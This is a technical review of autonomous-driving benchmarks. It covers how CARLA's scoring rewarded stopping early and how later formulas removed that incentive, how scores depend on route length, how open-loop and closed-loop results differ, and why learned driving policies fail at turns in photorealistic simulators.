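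The formula puts the average number of collisions in the exponent. If collisions happen at random, at an average of one per kilometre, some drives have few collisions and pull the mean score up. The penalty then averages e^(−0.4d) after d kilometres. The best stopping point moves to 2.5 km, with a mean score of 9.2, while finishing the route earns a mean score of 1.8. The incentive to stop early is a little weaker but has the same form.

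Zimmerlin and colleagues tested the strategy on their own policy, a version of TransFuser++, which learns by imitation and drives with a camera and a laser scanner. They estimated I at 0.43, which puts the best stopping point at 1.18 km, and programmed the car to stop after 1.5 km to allow for error. On CARLA's 20 long validation routes, the driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, while route completion fell from 69% to 11%. They calculated that stopping early raises the driving score on a 10.3 km route whenever I is below 0.907, and that one vehicle collision every 5.3 km is enough to bring I that low.

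None of the good entries on the official test server had completed more than 18.1% of the distance. Zimmerlin and colleagues inferred that they had all stopped early, whether by design or not. Scores from that period therefore reflect little more than the first kilometre or two of each route.

### Scores that do not reward stopping

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a replacement, the normalised driving score, which multiplies route completion by I, the penalty per kilometre, instead of by the penalty for the whole drive. The policy in the example then gets 60 points for finishing and 12 for stopping at 2 km. Because this change makes scores much higher, they also multiplied every penalty factor by 0.2, so a vehicle collision counts as 0.12. The example scores then fall to 12 and 2.4. On the validation routes, TransFuser++ scored 4.94 when it drove on and 2.27 when it stopped, so driving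 on now earns the higher score.

*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) adopted this score for the validation routes because the ordinary score can fall as a car with a constant infraction rate completes more of its route. The paper's planner, also called PlanT 2.0, learns by imitation and gets the positions of other road users directly from the simulator. It scored 28.6, against 61.55 for PDM-Lite, the rule-based program that produced its training data. The paper kept the ordinary driving score for shorter benchmarks, where a single collision can lower the normalised score far more. One vehicle collision on a 150 m route is a rate of 6.7 per kilometre, which would reduce the normalised score to about 3 even without the harsher factors, while the ordinary score would be 60.

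CARLA changed its own formula as well. CARLA announced that from March 2025 a new infraction score would end the stopping strategy, which participants had discovered over time. In version 2.1, the penalty for a route is

1 / (1 + Σ cⱼ nⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ the coefficient in the table above. The policy with one vehicle collision per kilometre now gets 100 / 8, or 12.5 points, for finishing the 10 km route and 8.3 for stopping at 2 km. At a constant rate of infractions, driving further always raises the score.

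Stopping early can still improve the score if the road ahead is much worse than the road behind. After 2 km with two collisions, continuing lowers the expected score if the expected collision rate from there on is more than about 1.7 per kilometre. A team that knew in advance where the route's difficult junctions were could therefore gain a little by parking the car before them.

Scores still depend on route length under the new formula. At one vehicle collision per kilometre, a policy scores 59 on a 1 km route, 12.5 on a 10 km route and 1.4 on a 100 km route. Under either version, a policy will therefore score lower on longer routes even if its collision rate stays the same. CARLA advises against comparing scores between the two versions, although they use the same routes and scenarios.

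### How long the tests are

The common tests differ in length by a factor of about 300. The last column below shows how many drives would fail if a policy had a constant hazard of 0.05 per kilometre, the example rate used earlier.

| Test | Number of drives | Length of each | Share that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, first version | 12,146 | One 4-second plan, about 40 m at 36 km/h | 0.2% |
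| Bench2Drive | 220 | About 150 m | 0.7% |
| Longest6 v2 | 36 | About 1.5 km | 7% |
| CARLA validation routes | 20 | About 12.4 km | 46% |

Such a policy would fail once or twice in 33 km of driving on Bench2Drive, and about nine times in up to 248 km on the validation routes.

NAVSIM is too short for errors to build up. Its second version adds another 4 seconds from new starting positions, but *Driving on Memory* points out that these positions are legal and sensible. A policy that steers towards the kerb in the first 4 seconds therefore does not start the next 4 there.

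A kilometre is also harder on some benchmarks than on others. Each Bench2Drive route has one staged hazard, or scenario, which works out to nearly seven per kilometre. A validation route has around 100, or about eight per kilometre. Longest6 v2 uses routes from the first CARLA leaderboard and leaves out the harder scenarios that version 2.0 added. PlanT 2.0 scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive and 74.7 on Longest6 v2, and PDM-Lite scored 97 and 73. Both did worse on Longest6 v2, which is easier but has routes ten times as long.

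### Long routes cut into pieces

Testing the parts of a long route separately can help show whether driving the whole route adds difficulty beyond that of its parts. Zimmerlin and colleagues did this for a different purpose. They cut the validation routes, all in the simulated town Town13, into short routes with one scenario each, and sampled 400 of these so that common scenario types did not dominate.

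A TransFuser++ trained without data from Town13 completed 99% of the short routes and had an average infraction penalty of 0.86, for a driving score of 85. On the uncut routes, its driving score was 1.08. Because penalties multiply, a longer route can lower the score sharply even if the policy drives no worse as it goes on. If each scenario multiplies the penalty by 0.86 on average and the scenarios are independent, the average penalty falls to 0.22 after ten scenarios and 0.01 after thirty.

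The runs in which the car stopped on purpose give a rough check on whether the scenarios are independent, because nearly all of them ended at about the same distance. They covered 10.9% of the route on average, or roughly 11 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the average penalty factor would be 0.86¹¹, or 0.19. The measured factor was 0.34, so the cars picked up fewer penalties over consecutive scenarios than expected from the separate tests. If trouble in one scenario had made the next one harder, the factor should have been below 0.19.

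The two sets of runs are not perfectly comparable, because the policy on the long routes averaged the outputs of three networks and was probably slightly better than the one on the short routes. The scenario mix also differs, and the scenarios may not be evenly spaced. The short-route scores left out the penalty for driving too slowly, which should have made the long routes look worse by comparison. Still, the results rule out a strong build-up of errors in the first kilometre and a half, since that would have pushed the penalty well below the prediction.

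Some errors did lead to further errors within the same scenario. In one common failure, TransFuser++ moved into the oncoming lane to pass roadworks, stayed there after the traffic cones left its camera image, and hit an oncoming car. Such a sequence occurs at a single obstacle, so a short route captures it as well as a long one.

### The same planners on short and long routes

In *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues (2025) ran eight planners on several sets of CARLA routes and scored all of them with the version 2.1 formula. Two of the sets, Town05 Short and Town05 Long, are in the same town and have ten routes each. The short routes are 100 to 500 m long with three junctions each, and the long routes are 1 to 2 km long with ten junctions each. All eight planners scored lower on Town05 Long.

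Inverting the formula turns an average penalty into a number of collision equivalents. A penalty of 0.5, for instance, means the coefficients add up to 1, which is equivalent to 1.4 vehicle collisions. Dividing this number by the distance covered gives a rate per kilometre. The table lists this rate for five of the planners, assuming typical route lengths of 300 m and 1.5 km.

| Planner | Driving score, short | Driving score, long | Per km, short | Per km, long | Per 100 junctions, short | Per 100 junctions, long |
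|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 90.2 | 55.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2 | 11 |
| CaRL | 83.8 | 73.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 84.1 | 56.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 9 | 10 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 51.3 | 14.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 26 | 40 |
| InterFuser | 52.0 | 17.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 40 | 39 |

All five planners score lower on the longer routes, but their failure rates don't all change in the same direction. The rate per kilometre gets worse for one planner, stays level for one and improves for three. The rate per junction, which doesn't depend on the assumed route lengths, is nearly unchanged for PlanT 2.0 and InterFuser, worse for TransFuser++ and Diffusion-Planner, and better for CaRL.

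These rates are too uncertain to support a stronger conclusion. The ten short routes total about 3 km. TransFuser++ has an average penalty of 0.97 on them, which running one red light in ten drives would produce, so its apparent fivefold rise per junction could depend on a single event. If the short routes average 200 m instead of 300 m, every rate in the fourth column rises by half. Estimating infractions from an average penalty also undercounts them when some drives have many and others have none.

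In tests by Atasever and colleagues, planners that receive the true positions of objects from the simulator averaged 72 to 75 points over four sets of routes. TransFuser++, the best planner that relies on sensors, averaged 53.6, although it was competitive in tests of single traffic situations. They suggest that true positions help most on long routes, where errors in perception and control can add up.

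Most of that gap comes from TransFuser++'s score of 2.5 on Longest6, where it completed 4.6% of the distance, or about 70 m of a 1.5 km route. It completed 89% of the distance on Town05 Long and 97.5% on another set of 42 routes. Errors have no time to accumulate in 70 m, so something else must have gone wrong, possibly in the set-up. Without Longest6, TransFuser++ averages 70.6 points and the three planners with true positions average between 74.7 and 76.6. The remaining difference is small given so few routes, and one of the three sets is the short one.

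### Collision-free routes against distance

*Driving on Memory* comes closer to giving a survival curve. It compares two versions of one planner: DrivoR, which uses live camera images, and MemoryDrivoR, which doesn't. MemoryDrivoR instead uses compressed camera views from earlier drives, stored with their locations, and retrieves up to ten taken within 20 m of its current position. These views can show where the lanes, stop lines and crossings are, and whether a place tends to be busy, but not whether a pedestrian is on the crossing now or the light is red.

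In NAVSIM, the planner without live images scored 91.1 out of 100, close to the 93.7 of the version with cameras. On Bench2Drive, it succeeded on 9.5% of routes, compared with 30.5% for the camera version. It also had a lower share of routes still free of collisions with other road users, and this gap generally widened with distance driven.

The gap between the two planners can widen even if both hazards are constant, so a widening gap alone doesn't show that driving blind gets more dangerous the longer it goes on. Suppose, for illustration, that the camera planner collides at a rate of 1 per kilometre and the memory planner at 4 per kilometre.

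| Distance | Camera planner still collision-free | Memory planner still collision-free | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 95% | 82% | 13 |
| 100 m | 90% | 67% | 23 |
| 150 m | 86% | 55% | 31 |
| 460 m | 63% | 16% | 47 |
| 1 km | 37% | 2% | 35 |

The gap between the two planners grows for the first 460 m, then shrinks because few of the memory planner's drives are still collision-free by that point. Neither planner changes along the way. All Bench2Drive routes are shorter than 460 m, so they cover only the distance over which the gap grows.

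The logarithm of the collision-free share is more informative, because it falls in a straight line when the hazard is constant, and the steepness of the line is the hazard. If the memory planner's line bent downwards more than the camera planner's, the memory planner's relative danger would be rising with distance. Even then, the benchmark might explain the bend. Every car starts from a standstill and meets one staged scenario somewhere along its 150 m, so both planners' collisions probably cluster around that point.

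The curve also depends on how it treats drives that end without a collision. If the collision-free share is calculated over all routes, a car that gets stuck after 60 m still counts as collision-free at 150 m, which makes the later part of the curve overstate safety. A Kaplan–Meier estimate would remove that car from the count at 60 m. The routes MemoryDrivoR completed successfully were about 110 m long and took 79 seconds on average, a mean speed of 5 km/h including stops, so the planner stands still much of the time.

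Another experiment in the study separates the effect of a drive's length from the effect of closing the loop. It used RealEngine, a simulator that renders realistic images, to run the same 14 NAVSIM scenes in open loop and in closed loop over the same short time. The planner with memories scored 87.1 in open loop and 72.3 in closed loop, while the planner with cameras scored 86.6 and 88.2. The 16-point gap in closed loop therefore appeared without longer drives, and *Driving on Memory* attributes it to the car's speed and acceleration, which are part of the planner's input. At the first step these come from the human's recording, so if the car is already braking, the planner can infer that there is a reason to brake. After that, they reflect the planner's own driving and no longer provide this hint.

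In HUGSIM the drives were longer, lasting up to 56 seconds for the planner with memories, but the gap was small. That planner scored 32.2 and the one with cameras 36.4. The study suggests the gap was small because all 87 test scenarios derive from 12 mostly straight routes, where a planner rarely has to respond to other road users. Most of the gap comes from the 19 scenarios rated hard, where the planners scored 17.1 and 32.0 respectively, compared with 83.6 and 84.6 on the easy ones.

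This supports measuring exposure by the situations a planner meets as well as by kilometres or seconds. Extra time on a straight road adds little risk for a planner that cannot see traffic, but a pedestrian stepping out is dangerous even in the first 50 m. However, both planners, which had trained on NAVSIM data, did poorly in HUGSIM, scoring only 19.0 and 18.0 on the 33 scenarios of medium difficulty. Removing the cameras can't lower the score much in scenarios where the camera planner already fails.

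### How far a policy plans to drive

Exposure affects scores even within a single plan. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took real camera frames with a pedestrian near the car's path and edited the pedestrian out. They gave both versions to six published policies and compared their plans for the next 2.5 seconds. If a policy avoids pedestrians because it sees them, its plans should hit the pedestrian's recorded path more often when the pedestrian has been edited out.

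The table shows how far each policy planned to drive, relative to the human driver, and how often its plan led to a collision when the policy's speed input was set to 8 m/s.

| Policy | Planned distance (human = 1) | Collisions, pedestrian visible | Collisions, pedestrian removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
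| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 40.5% | 36.6% |

Hiding the pedestrian from the policies changed their collision rates by at most 3.9 points, and two policies collided slightly less often when they couldn't see the pedestrian. Collision rates differed much more between policies. Yang and colleagues concluded that collisions depend on how far a policy plans to drive, and that DiffusionDrive is safe here because its plans are short.

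Policies that plan longer drives do not always collide more often. Alpamayo 1.5 plans further than AutoVLA but collides about a third as often, and DiffusionDriveV2 collides least although two policies plan shorter drives. Dividing each collision rate by the planned distance brings SimLingo (18) close to DiffusionDrive (15), which suggests that distance explains much of the difference between those two. AutoVLA is still at 32 and DiffusionDriveV2 at 3.5 after the division, so something besides distance must matter for them. This comparison is crude because the distances come from frames at various speeds, while the collisions come from a fixed speed.

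A plan that covers less distance carries less risk, but the car then needs more plans to finish the route. If DiffusionDrive really drove at half the human's speed, it would need twice as many plans per kilometre, and much of its apparent safety would disappear if failures were counted per kilometre. MemoryDrivoR does something similar, though milder, in NAVSIM. It slows down in places that are usually busy, so it meets fewer road users within the 4 seconds that are scored.

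The experiment was open loop, so these percentages are not crash rates. SimLingo had trained only in simulation, which may partly explain its poor result on real images.

### An early survival analysis

Kowol and colleagues analysed simulated drives in which a person, rather than a learned policy, controlled the car. A neural network labelled every pixel of the simulated camera image as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on, and the driver saw only these coloured labels, the speed and the current traffic light. A second person, the safety driver, saw the normal image and took over when a situation became dangerous, which ended the drive.

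A failure therefore means that a person judged a collision was coming, and the cause is usually something the network failed to label. Steering errors cannot compound as they might with a learned policy, because a person can hold a lane even with a rough view of the road. The set-up isolates perception failures, which occur whenever the network misses something important.

Kowol and colleagues first used a network whose training they had stopped early, so that failures would come quickly. The safety driver intervened every 3.34 km on average with this network. The team then compared networks trained on three different sets of images, one of which included added frames from just before earlier interventions.

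| Training images | Distance driven | Interventions | Mean distance to an intervention | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 121 km | 13 | 7.7 km | 14.3 km |
| More pedestrians | 163 km | 21 | 7.5 km | 10.5 km |
| Dangerous moments added | 153 km | 11 | 13.8 km | 8.7 km |

The rates are 0.11, 0.13 and 0.07 interventions per kilometre. The table also gives some indication of how the hazard changes with distance, even without the location of each failure. If the hazard is constant, the standard deviation of the distance to failure equals its mean. With the ordinary mix, the standard deviation is 1.8 times the mean, which suggests either a mixture of easy and difficult drives or a hazard that falls with distance. With the dangerous moments added, it is 0.6 times the mean, as expected if the hazard rises with distance.

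Eleven or thirteen events are too few to settle either question, and one very long drive can inflate a standard deviation. The human drivers also made fewer mistakes as they became used to the coloured images, and Kowol and colleagues suspect that they sometimes compensated for objects the network had missed. A change in hazard for these reasons would mostly reflect the drivers' behaviour rather than the network's.

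The later experiments measured the time until an intervention in drives of at most 600 seconds, in rain, in fog or at night, with a network trained on sunny days. At the 50 km/h speed limit set for the drivers, a 600-second drive covers at most 8.3 km.

### Failures by position on the route

None of the studies in this section reports a hazard rate by position on the route. *Driving on Memory* comes closest. A hazard rate could be estimated from its curves and the number of cars still driving at each distance, but only for routes of about 150 m.

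The data for longer routes may already exist. For every route, CARLA's software saves the coordinates of each infraction, the length of the route and why the run ended. Matching the first infraction to its place on the route would give the distance to first failure, and runs without infractions would count as censored observations. Later infractions in the same run are less useful, because the first may have caused them. Gerstenecker and colleagues saw PlanT 2.0 accelerate after collisions in many cases, often into further ones, because its training data contained no crashes.

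For most learned policies, such an analysis would run out of drives without infractions early. In the runs that stopped on purpose, the TransFuser++ trained on all towns had the equivalent of about 1.2 vehicle collisions per kilometre. At that rate, only one drive in 400 would still be free of infractions after 5 km, and the published results come from only 60 drives. PDM-Lite, which is rule-based rather than learned, had the equivalent of about 0.14 per kilometre, so roughly a quarter of its drives should reach 10 km without an infraction.

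Starting some cars shortly before a place where failures cluster, as suggested earlier, would get around the shortage. For a fair comparison, the cars that drove from the beginning would have to include those that continued after minor infractions, because errors have not built up in the cars with a clean record.

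## Why policies fail turns

Failures cluster at turns, and *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by starting cars just before them. The LaWanle benchmark contains 269 left and right turns of about 90 degrees at crossroads and T-junctions. They come from three simulators that reconstruct recorded drives as photorealistic scenes: 99 from HUGSIM, 57 from AlpaSim, and 113 from Odyssey, which has 100 city routes of up to 100 seconds each. A human driver made each turn in the original recording, so each has a human path for comparison.

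### What counts as passing a turn

The test covers the road from 20 m before the junction entry to 5 m past the exit. A policy fails if its car causes a collision with another vehicle, leaves the drivable area, does not take the turn, stalls, or never reaches the junction. The rule is lenient, since a car that crosses a lane marking or runs a red light can still pass. If another vehicle causes a collision, the turn is not counted.

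Gao and colleagues tested six published policies and their own, Lao Siji. UniAD and DrivoR plan from camera images without a language model. WA-JEPA also predicts how the scene will develop. AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 use language models, and garage is a relative of TransFuser that its developers trained further in AlpaSim. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built their policy from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane but cannot turn at junctions.

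| Policy | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM | Most common failure on HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4% | 9% | 57% | Leaves the road |
| AutoVLA | 19% | 13% | 42% | Leaves the road |
| DrivoR | 13% | 38% | 54% | Does not take the turn |
| WA-JEPA | 9% | 33% | 68% | Does not take the turn |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66% | 28% | 42% | Stalls |
| garage | 54% | 41% | 51% | Leaves the road |
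| Lao Siji | 76% | 56% | 47% | Leaves the road |
| Recorded human | 100% | 89% | 88% | Collision |

The human figures come from replaying recorded drives, and they understate how well a person could drive. On HUGSIM, the replayed car cannot react to the vehicles the simulator adds, and all its failures are collisions with them. In its failures on Odyssey, a corner of the car crosses the mapped edge of the road by less than 0.8 m.

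Five of the seven policies have a home simulator, on which their developers trained them or reported results. Each of the five passes its largest share of turns there, with an average of 64%, compared with 36% on the other two simulators. The table therefore doesn't reliably show which policy turns best in general. The HUGSIM column is also imprecise, because its 99 turns are at only 22 places. WA-JEPA's 68% has a 95% interval from 51% to 83%, and only 4 of the 21 pairs of policies differ clearly.

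The released policies' failed turns end with the car leaving the road in 38% of cases on AlpaSim, 39% on Odyssey and 48% on HUGSIM. Only about a tenth end in an at-fault collision with another vehicle. When the car leaves the road or hits something on HUGSIM, most policies tend to cut the corner, while WA-JEPA and Alpamayo 1.5 more often run wide.

### The same policies in open loop

Four of the released policies have a score on NAVSIM, the open-loop benchmark of 4-second plans. Gao and colleagues took the 2,406 NAVSIM moments in which the human driver turned by at least 30° within 4 seconds. They counted a plan as successful if it turned at least half as far as the driver in the same direction, stayed on the road, and avoided collisions, wrong-way driving and running red lights. The four policies succeed on 86 to 95% of these moments. In closed loop, they pass between 9% and 68% of turns,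 depending on the policy and the simulator, even though the rule there is more lenient.

The open-loop test is easier because the human driver has already set up or begun the turn. About half of the test moments begin with the car in mid-turn, and the policies almost always continue the turn. At the start of a turn, the human has already brought the car to a sensible speed and position, and the road layout alone is often enough to show where to go. Like *LaWanle*, *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports a large gap between open-loop and closed-loop results. Its results are from photorealistic simulators, for planners that generate their paths by diffusion or a similar method.

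### Turns against straight road

Gao and colleagues compared turns with straight stretches of the same length, 56.5 m, to check whether the policies drive badly everywhere. DrivoR, WA-JEPA, garage and Lao Siji pass 33 to 56% of Odyssey's turns and 87 to 91% of its straight stretches. UniAD and AutoVLA also have trouble on the straight stretches, passing only 54% and 67% of them, respectively.

Part of this gap comes from how failures are counted. A car fails a straight stretch only by leaving the road or causing a collision, but it can also fail a turn by stalling, going the wrong way or never reaching it. The four better policies leave the road or cause a collision on about 36 to 42% of the turns they reach, still far more than on straight stretches (9 to 13%).

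If a policy fails 40% of turns and 10% of straight stretches, one turn adds as much risk as about 270 m of straight road. On a route with one turn for every 270 m of straight road, turns would account for half of the risk and about a sixth of the distance.

### Turns that the car never reaches

On Odyssey, the released policies do not reach 16 to 40% of the turns in time to be scored, 161 turns in total. For 114 of these, the simulator had already ended the drive because the car had left its route, nearly always at an earlier junction. For another 32, the car arrived after the scoring window had closed, and for the remaining 15, the drive hit the time limit. The simulator does not end a drive when the car collides with something.

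*LaWanle* counts a turn that the car never reached as a failure, so one mistake can count as several failures. Suppose a route has three turns, a policy passes each turn it reaches with probability 0.5, and any failure ends the drive. The policy then passes the first turn on 50% of drives, the second on 25% and the third on 12.5%. The average pass rate is 29%, and the policy appears to get worse along the route. The hazard rate, which is the chance of failing a turn the car has reached, stays at 50% throughout.

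When only the turns each policy reached are counted, AutoVLA's pass rate on Odyssey rises from 13% to 21%, and Alpamayo 1.5's from 28% to 39%. Lao Siji's rate hardly changes because it failed to reach only 1% of the turns. Its lead on Odyssey comes mostly from staying on the route. On the 46 turns that all seven policies reached, Lao Siji passes 47% and ranks fifth, behind garage at 57%, though the differences could be due to chance. Gao and colleagues had studied 26 of the 113 Odyssey turns with Lao Siji before they drew up the list of turns. Without those 26, Lao Siji's overall pass rate falls from 56% to 52%, which is still the highest.

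### Eight starts for the same turn

In HUGSIM's full scenarios, the drive ends before the car reaches 38 to 53% of the turns, depending on the policy. Gao and colleagues therefore placed the car shortly before each turn and let the policy drive from there, using eight different starts. The standard start is 25 m before the junction entry. Six others vary it by moving the car 0.5 m to either side, turning it 3° either way, or making it 1 m/s faster or slower. The eighth is 40 m before the entry. Where a scenario begins too close to the junction for these distances, the starts are closer.

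They then compared the standard start with a drive through the whole scenario. The outcome was the same in 316 of 363 cases, and the average difference in pass rate was zero, with a 95% interval from −3 to +4 percentage points. On HUGSIM, cars that had driven the whole scenario did not fail more turns than cars that had just started, which is evidence against errors building up over the drive.

This comparison covers only turns that the car reached in the full drive, so it leaves out drives that had already gone badly wrong. It is also limited to drives of at most 100 seconds, the maximum length of a HUGSIM scenario. On Odyssey, a start at the turn matched the full drive in only 9 of 12 cases, whereas two slightly different starts of the same turn matched each other in all 120 cases. The earlier part of an Odyssey drive may therefore affect the turn, or the mismatch may come from the way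 the simulator restarts. For this reason, the results on Odyssey and AlpaSim come from full drives, and only HUGSIM has the eight starts.

Every policy except AutoVLA passes from some starts and fails from others on 23 to 41% of the HUGSIM turns. AutoVLA does so on 69%. These turns allow a comparison between a passing and a failing drive by the same policy at the same junction.

Failing and passing starts differ little on the approach to a turn. The policies have removed the initial offsets in heading and speed by 10 m before the entry. At that point, the car's heading is within 2° of the passing starts for the same turn in four starts out of five, but two in five of these still fail. When each failing start is paired with a passing start of the same turn, the failing car is further from the human's heading in 42 to 63% of pairs before the entry, close to an even split, and in 82% of pairs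 5 m past the entry.

Sideways offsets last longer. At the entry, most policies still have a fifth to a half of the original 50 cm offset, and AutoVLA has two thirds. For UniAD and Lao Siji, cars that arrive further from the human's path are more likely to fail, so part of their failure comes from the approach. But an offset that halves every 25 m would shrink from 50 cm to about 3 cm over 100 m. If sideways errors fade at this rate along the rest of the route, an error made several junctions earlier should have almost no effect.

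### Turning the car by a few degrees

The paired starts show where good and bad drives separate, but not what causes the failure. Gao and colleagues changed the car's heading directly. On turns that a policy normally passes, they stopped the simulation at the junction entry, rotated the car on the spot and let the policy continue. The table gives the number of turns the policy then failed.

| Change at the junction entry | garage, AlpaSim | Lao Siji, AlpaSim | WA-JEPA, HUGSIM |
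|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate 2° towards the inside of the turn | 1 of 17 | 1 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Rotate 4° towards the inside | 3 of 17 | 5 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Rotate 6° towards the inside | 4 of 17 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Rotate 4° towards the outside | 0 of 17 | 0 of 26 | 14 of 44 |
| Shift sideways by 5 cm | 0 of 34 | 1 of 54 | 0 of 88 |

Rotating the car by 4° in one direction makes each policy fail between a fifth and a third of the turns, while rotating it the other way caused no failures. The harmful direction is towards the inside of the turn for garage and Lao Siji, and towards the outside for WA-JEPA. Repeating a run without any change reproduced it exactly, so the extra failures come from the rotation. The 5 cm shift is a weak control, because a car that holds a 4° error for 10 m ends up 70 cm off its line. Rotation in the harmless direction is a better control, because it disturbs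 the car just as much as rotation in the harmful one.

The counts are small, and with 3 failures in 17 turns, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 4% to 43%. WA-JEPA's 44 turns are at no more than 22 places, so a few places may account for many of its 14 failures. The test the group specified in advance used the inward rotation. By that test, heading error causes failures in Lao Siji but not in WA-JEPA.

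A second experiment tested a heading correction on failed turns. At each step, the simulator measured how far the car's heading differed from the human's path and rotated the policy's plan by that angle to compensate. The typical correction was 0.7° on AlpaSim and 1.8° on Odyssey. On AlpaSim, the correction rescued 7 of 10 failed turns for garage and 9 of 19 for Lao Siji. On Odyssey, it rescued 20 of 42 failed turns across three policies whose cars had run wide. In total, it rescued 36 of 71 turns, or about half. Rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued 3 of 71. Correcting the car's sideways position as well rescued no additional turns.

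This correction is useful only for diagnosis, because a real car has no human path to compare with. It shows that many of these plans were close to good enough and needed about a degree more rotation in the right direction, but not why the policies fell short. The controller, which converts plans into steering, also affects whether a policy passes a turn. On Odyssey, Lao Siji passed all 12 selected turns with the usual controller but only 6 with one like AlpaSim's, which tended to cut the corner.

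Gao and colleagues also tested several other explanations. Giving DrivoR its turn command earlier rescued 2 of 20 failed turns, compared with none of 20 in the control runs. When garage planned at every simulator step, 3 of 12 turns were rescued, fewer than the 4 of 12 rescued by a trivial change to the start. Entry speed remains a possible cause, because limiting Lao Siji to the human's speed on Odyssey rescued 5 of 17 turns, compared with 1 of 20 in the control.

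Errors do compound in these results, but over a short distance. Inside a junction, 2 to 3% of garage's plans are wrong when it plans from positions on the human's path, compared with 12% when it plans from positions it reached itself. In the three-state model described earlier, this corresponds to a car that recovers quickly on the approach and slowly inside the junction. The hazard rises within the turn, but a car that gets through starts the next straight with little of the error left. A route with twice as many turns therefore has about twice the accumulated hazard from turning, wherever the turns come.

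### Turns that the policy does not take

Heading errors do not explain why WA-JEPA and DrivoR often drive straight on instead of turning. Gao and colleagues changed only WA-JEPA's command, from left to right, at T-junctions. The end of its plan moved by less than one degree, while the plans of UniAD and AutoVLA moved by about 80°.

WA-JEPA seems never to have needed the command during training. When it was told to go straight in 300 NAVSIM test turns, its plan still followed the recorded turn 279 times, because the images alone showed where the car was going. Images are less helpful at junctions with several exits. On Odyssey, WA-JEPA reached the correct exit at 86% of junctions with only one possible exit and at 65% of those with more than one.

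DrivoR responds to the command mainly at low speed, probably because the human drivers in its training data had usually slowed down before they turned. Gao and colleagues gave it a false speed reading of 2 m/s in 110 turns that it had previously missed. It then turned in 63 of the 110 and passed 33. Actually slowing the car to 2.5 m/s also made it turn in 63, but it passed only 13, because it stalled in the junction or swung into the kerb.

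*Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025) independently found that planners of DrivoR's type, which score many candidate paths and pick one, do not reliably follow navigation commands. It attributes this to training data in which each intersection appears with only one command. Training on nearly 15,000 added intersection scenarios with alternative commands made the planners easier to direct. This kind of failure depends on how many junctions offer a choice, so it would never appear on a long road without exits.

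### Training a policy to turn

Gao and colleagues trained Lao Siji in two stages, keeping openpilot's vision network fixed and training only the layers behind it, about 5% of the parameters. In the first stage, the policy learned from recorded human drives, including some views from positions slightly off the human's path. The second stage used a form of DAgger. DAgger's formal guarantee does not strictly cover neural networks. The policy drove in AlpaSim, and a program with access to the map provided paths back to the lane from the positions the policy reached, as training labels.

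| Simulator | Turns passed by original openpilot | Turns passed after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| AlpaSim | 19% | 76% |
| Odyssey | 11% | 56% |
| HUGSIM | 3% | 47% |

The second stage raised the pass rate on AlpaSim from 51% to 76%. The policy had not trained in the other two simulators, although 68 of Odyssey's 100 scenes overlap with recordings used in its training. The policy showed no advantage on those scenes, but the comparison could have detected only a large one.

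Training without the positions that came with a path back to the lane lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 points on each simulator. This may understate the value of the policy's own driving as training data, because the training still included other positions the policy had reached, without a path to follow. The second stage also added rules that control the car's speed. Removing them lowered the overall AlpaSim score from 0.91 to 0.79 but did not clearly change the number of turns passed.

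On Odyssey, most of the improvement from the second stage came from reaching junctions that the earlier version had missed. On turns that both versions reached, the gain was only 2.4 points, with an interval from −8 to +13. *OPTED* (2026) independently supports training on a policy's own driving. It fine-tuned two other policies this way in AlpaSim, and they did better than with other fine-tuning methods and about as well as with reinforcement learning, which needed far more resources. Its test scenes include motorways and country roads, so the result is not specific to turns.

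Small heading errors cause many failures, so Gao and colleagues trained Lao Siji further on examples of recovering from them. They made these examples by pushing the car off its line at junctions and labelling the way back. They also trained a control version for the same number of steps without new data. When they pushed the car during AlpaSim turns, the version trained on recovery data completed 23 of 27 turns without incident, compared with 14 for the control.

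On ordinary turns, the new version passed no more than the control on any of the three simulators, and on HUGSIM it passed 17 percentage points fewer. It had learned to steer back towards the route line it received as input. Moving that line sideways by 1.75 m moved its plan by 38% of the shift, compared with 17% for the control. Odyssey's route lines often lie outside the lane at corners. On 12 Odyssey turns that Lao Siji had originally driven without incident, the new version succeeded on 2 with Odyssey's route line and 11 with an accurate one.

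The group then repeated the recovery training with deliberately inaccurate routes, so that the policy could not rely on them. They trained two such versions three times each, and the pass rates on Odyssey turns were 8 and 9 points higher than those of the starting policies. But the control also improved when the group trained it for equally long, and neither version was clearly better than it. The group trained this longer control from only one of the three starting policies, so a small benefit is still possible.

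These results suggest that pushing a car off its line is not enough to test recovery. The retrained policy recovered much better from such pushes, but it completed no more turns on its own. A useful test would have to reproduce the errors the policy itself makes, and check whether it corrects them using its view of the road or another input that makes the correction easier.

### Left turns across traffic

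Most failed turns in *LaWanle* involve no other vehicle, but that may change as steering improves. On Odyssey, at-fault collisions end 22% of Lao Siji's turns, compared with 4 to 11% for the released policies. In *Lao Siji*, Gao and colleagues score the policy on 433 AlpaSim scenes, and the results show the same pattern. Between the first training stage and the finished policy, failures from leaving the road or the route fell from 56 scenes to 16, while failures from at-fault front collisions stayed at 15.

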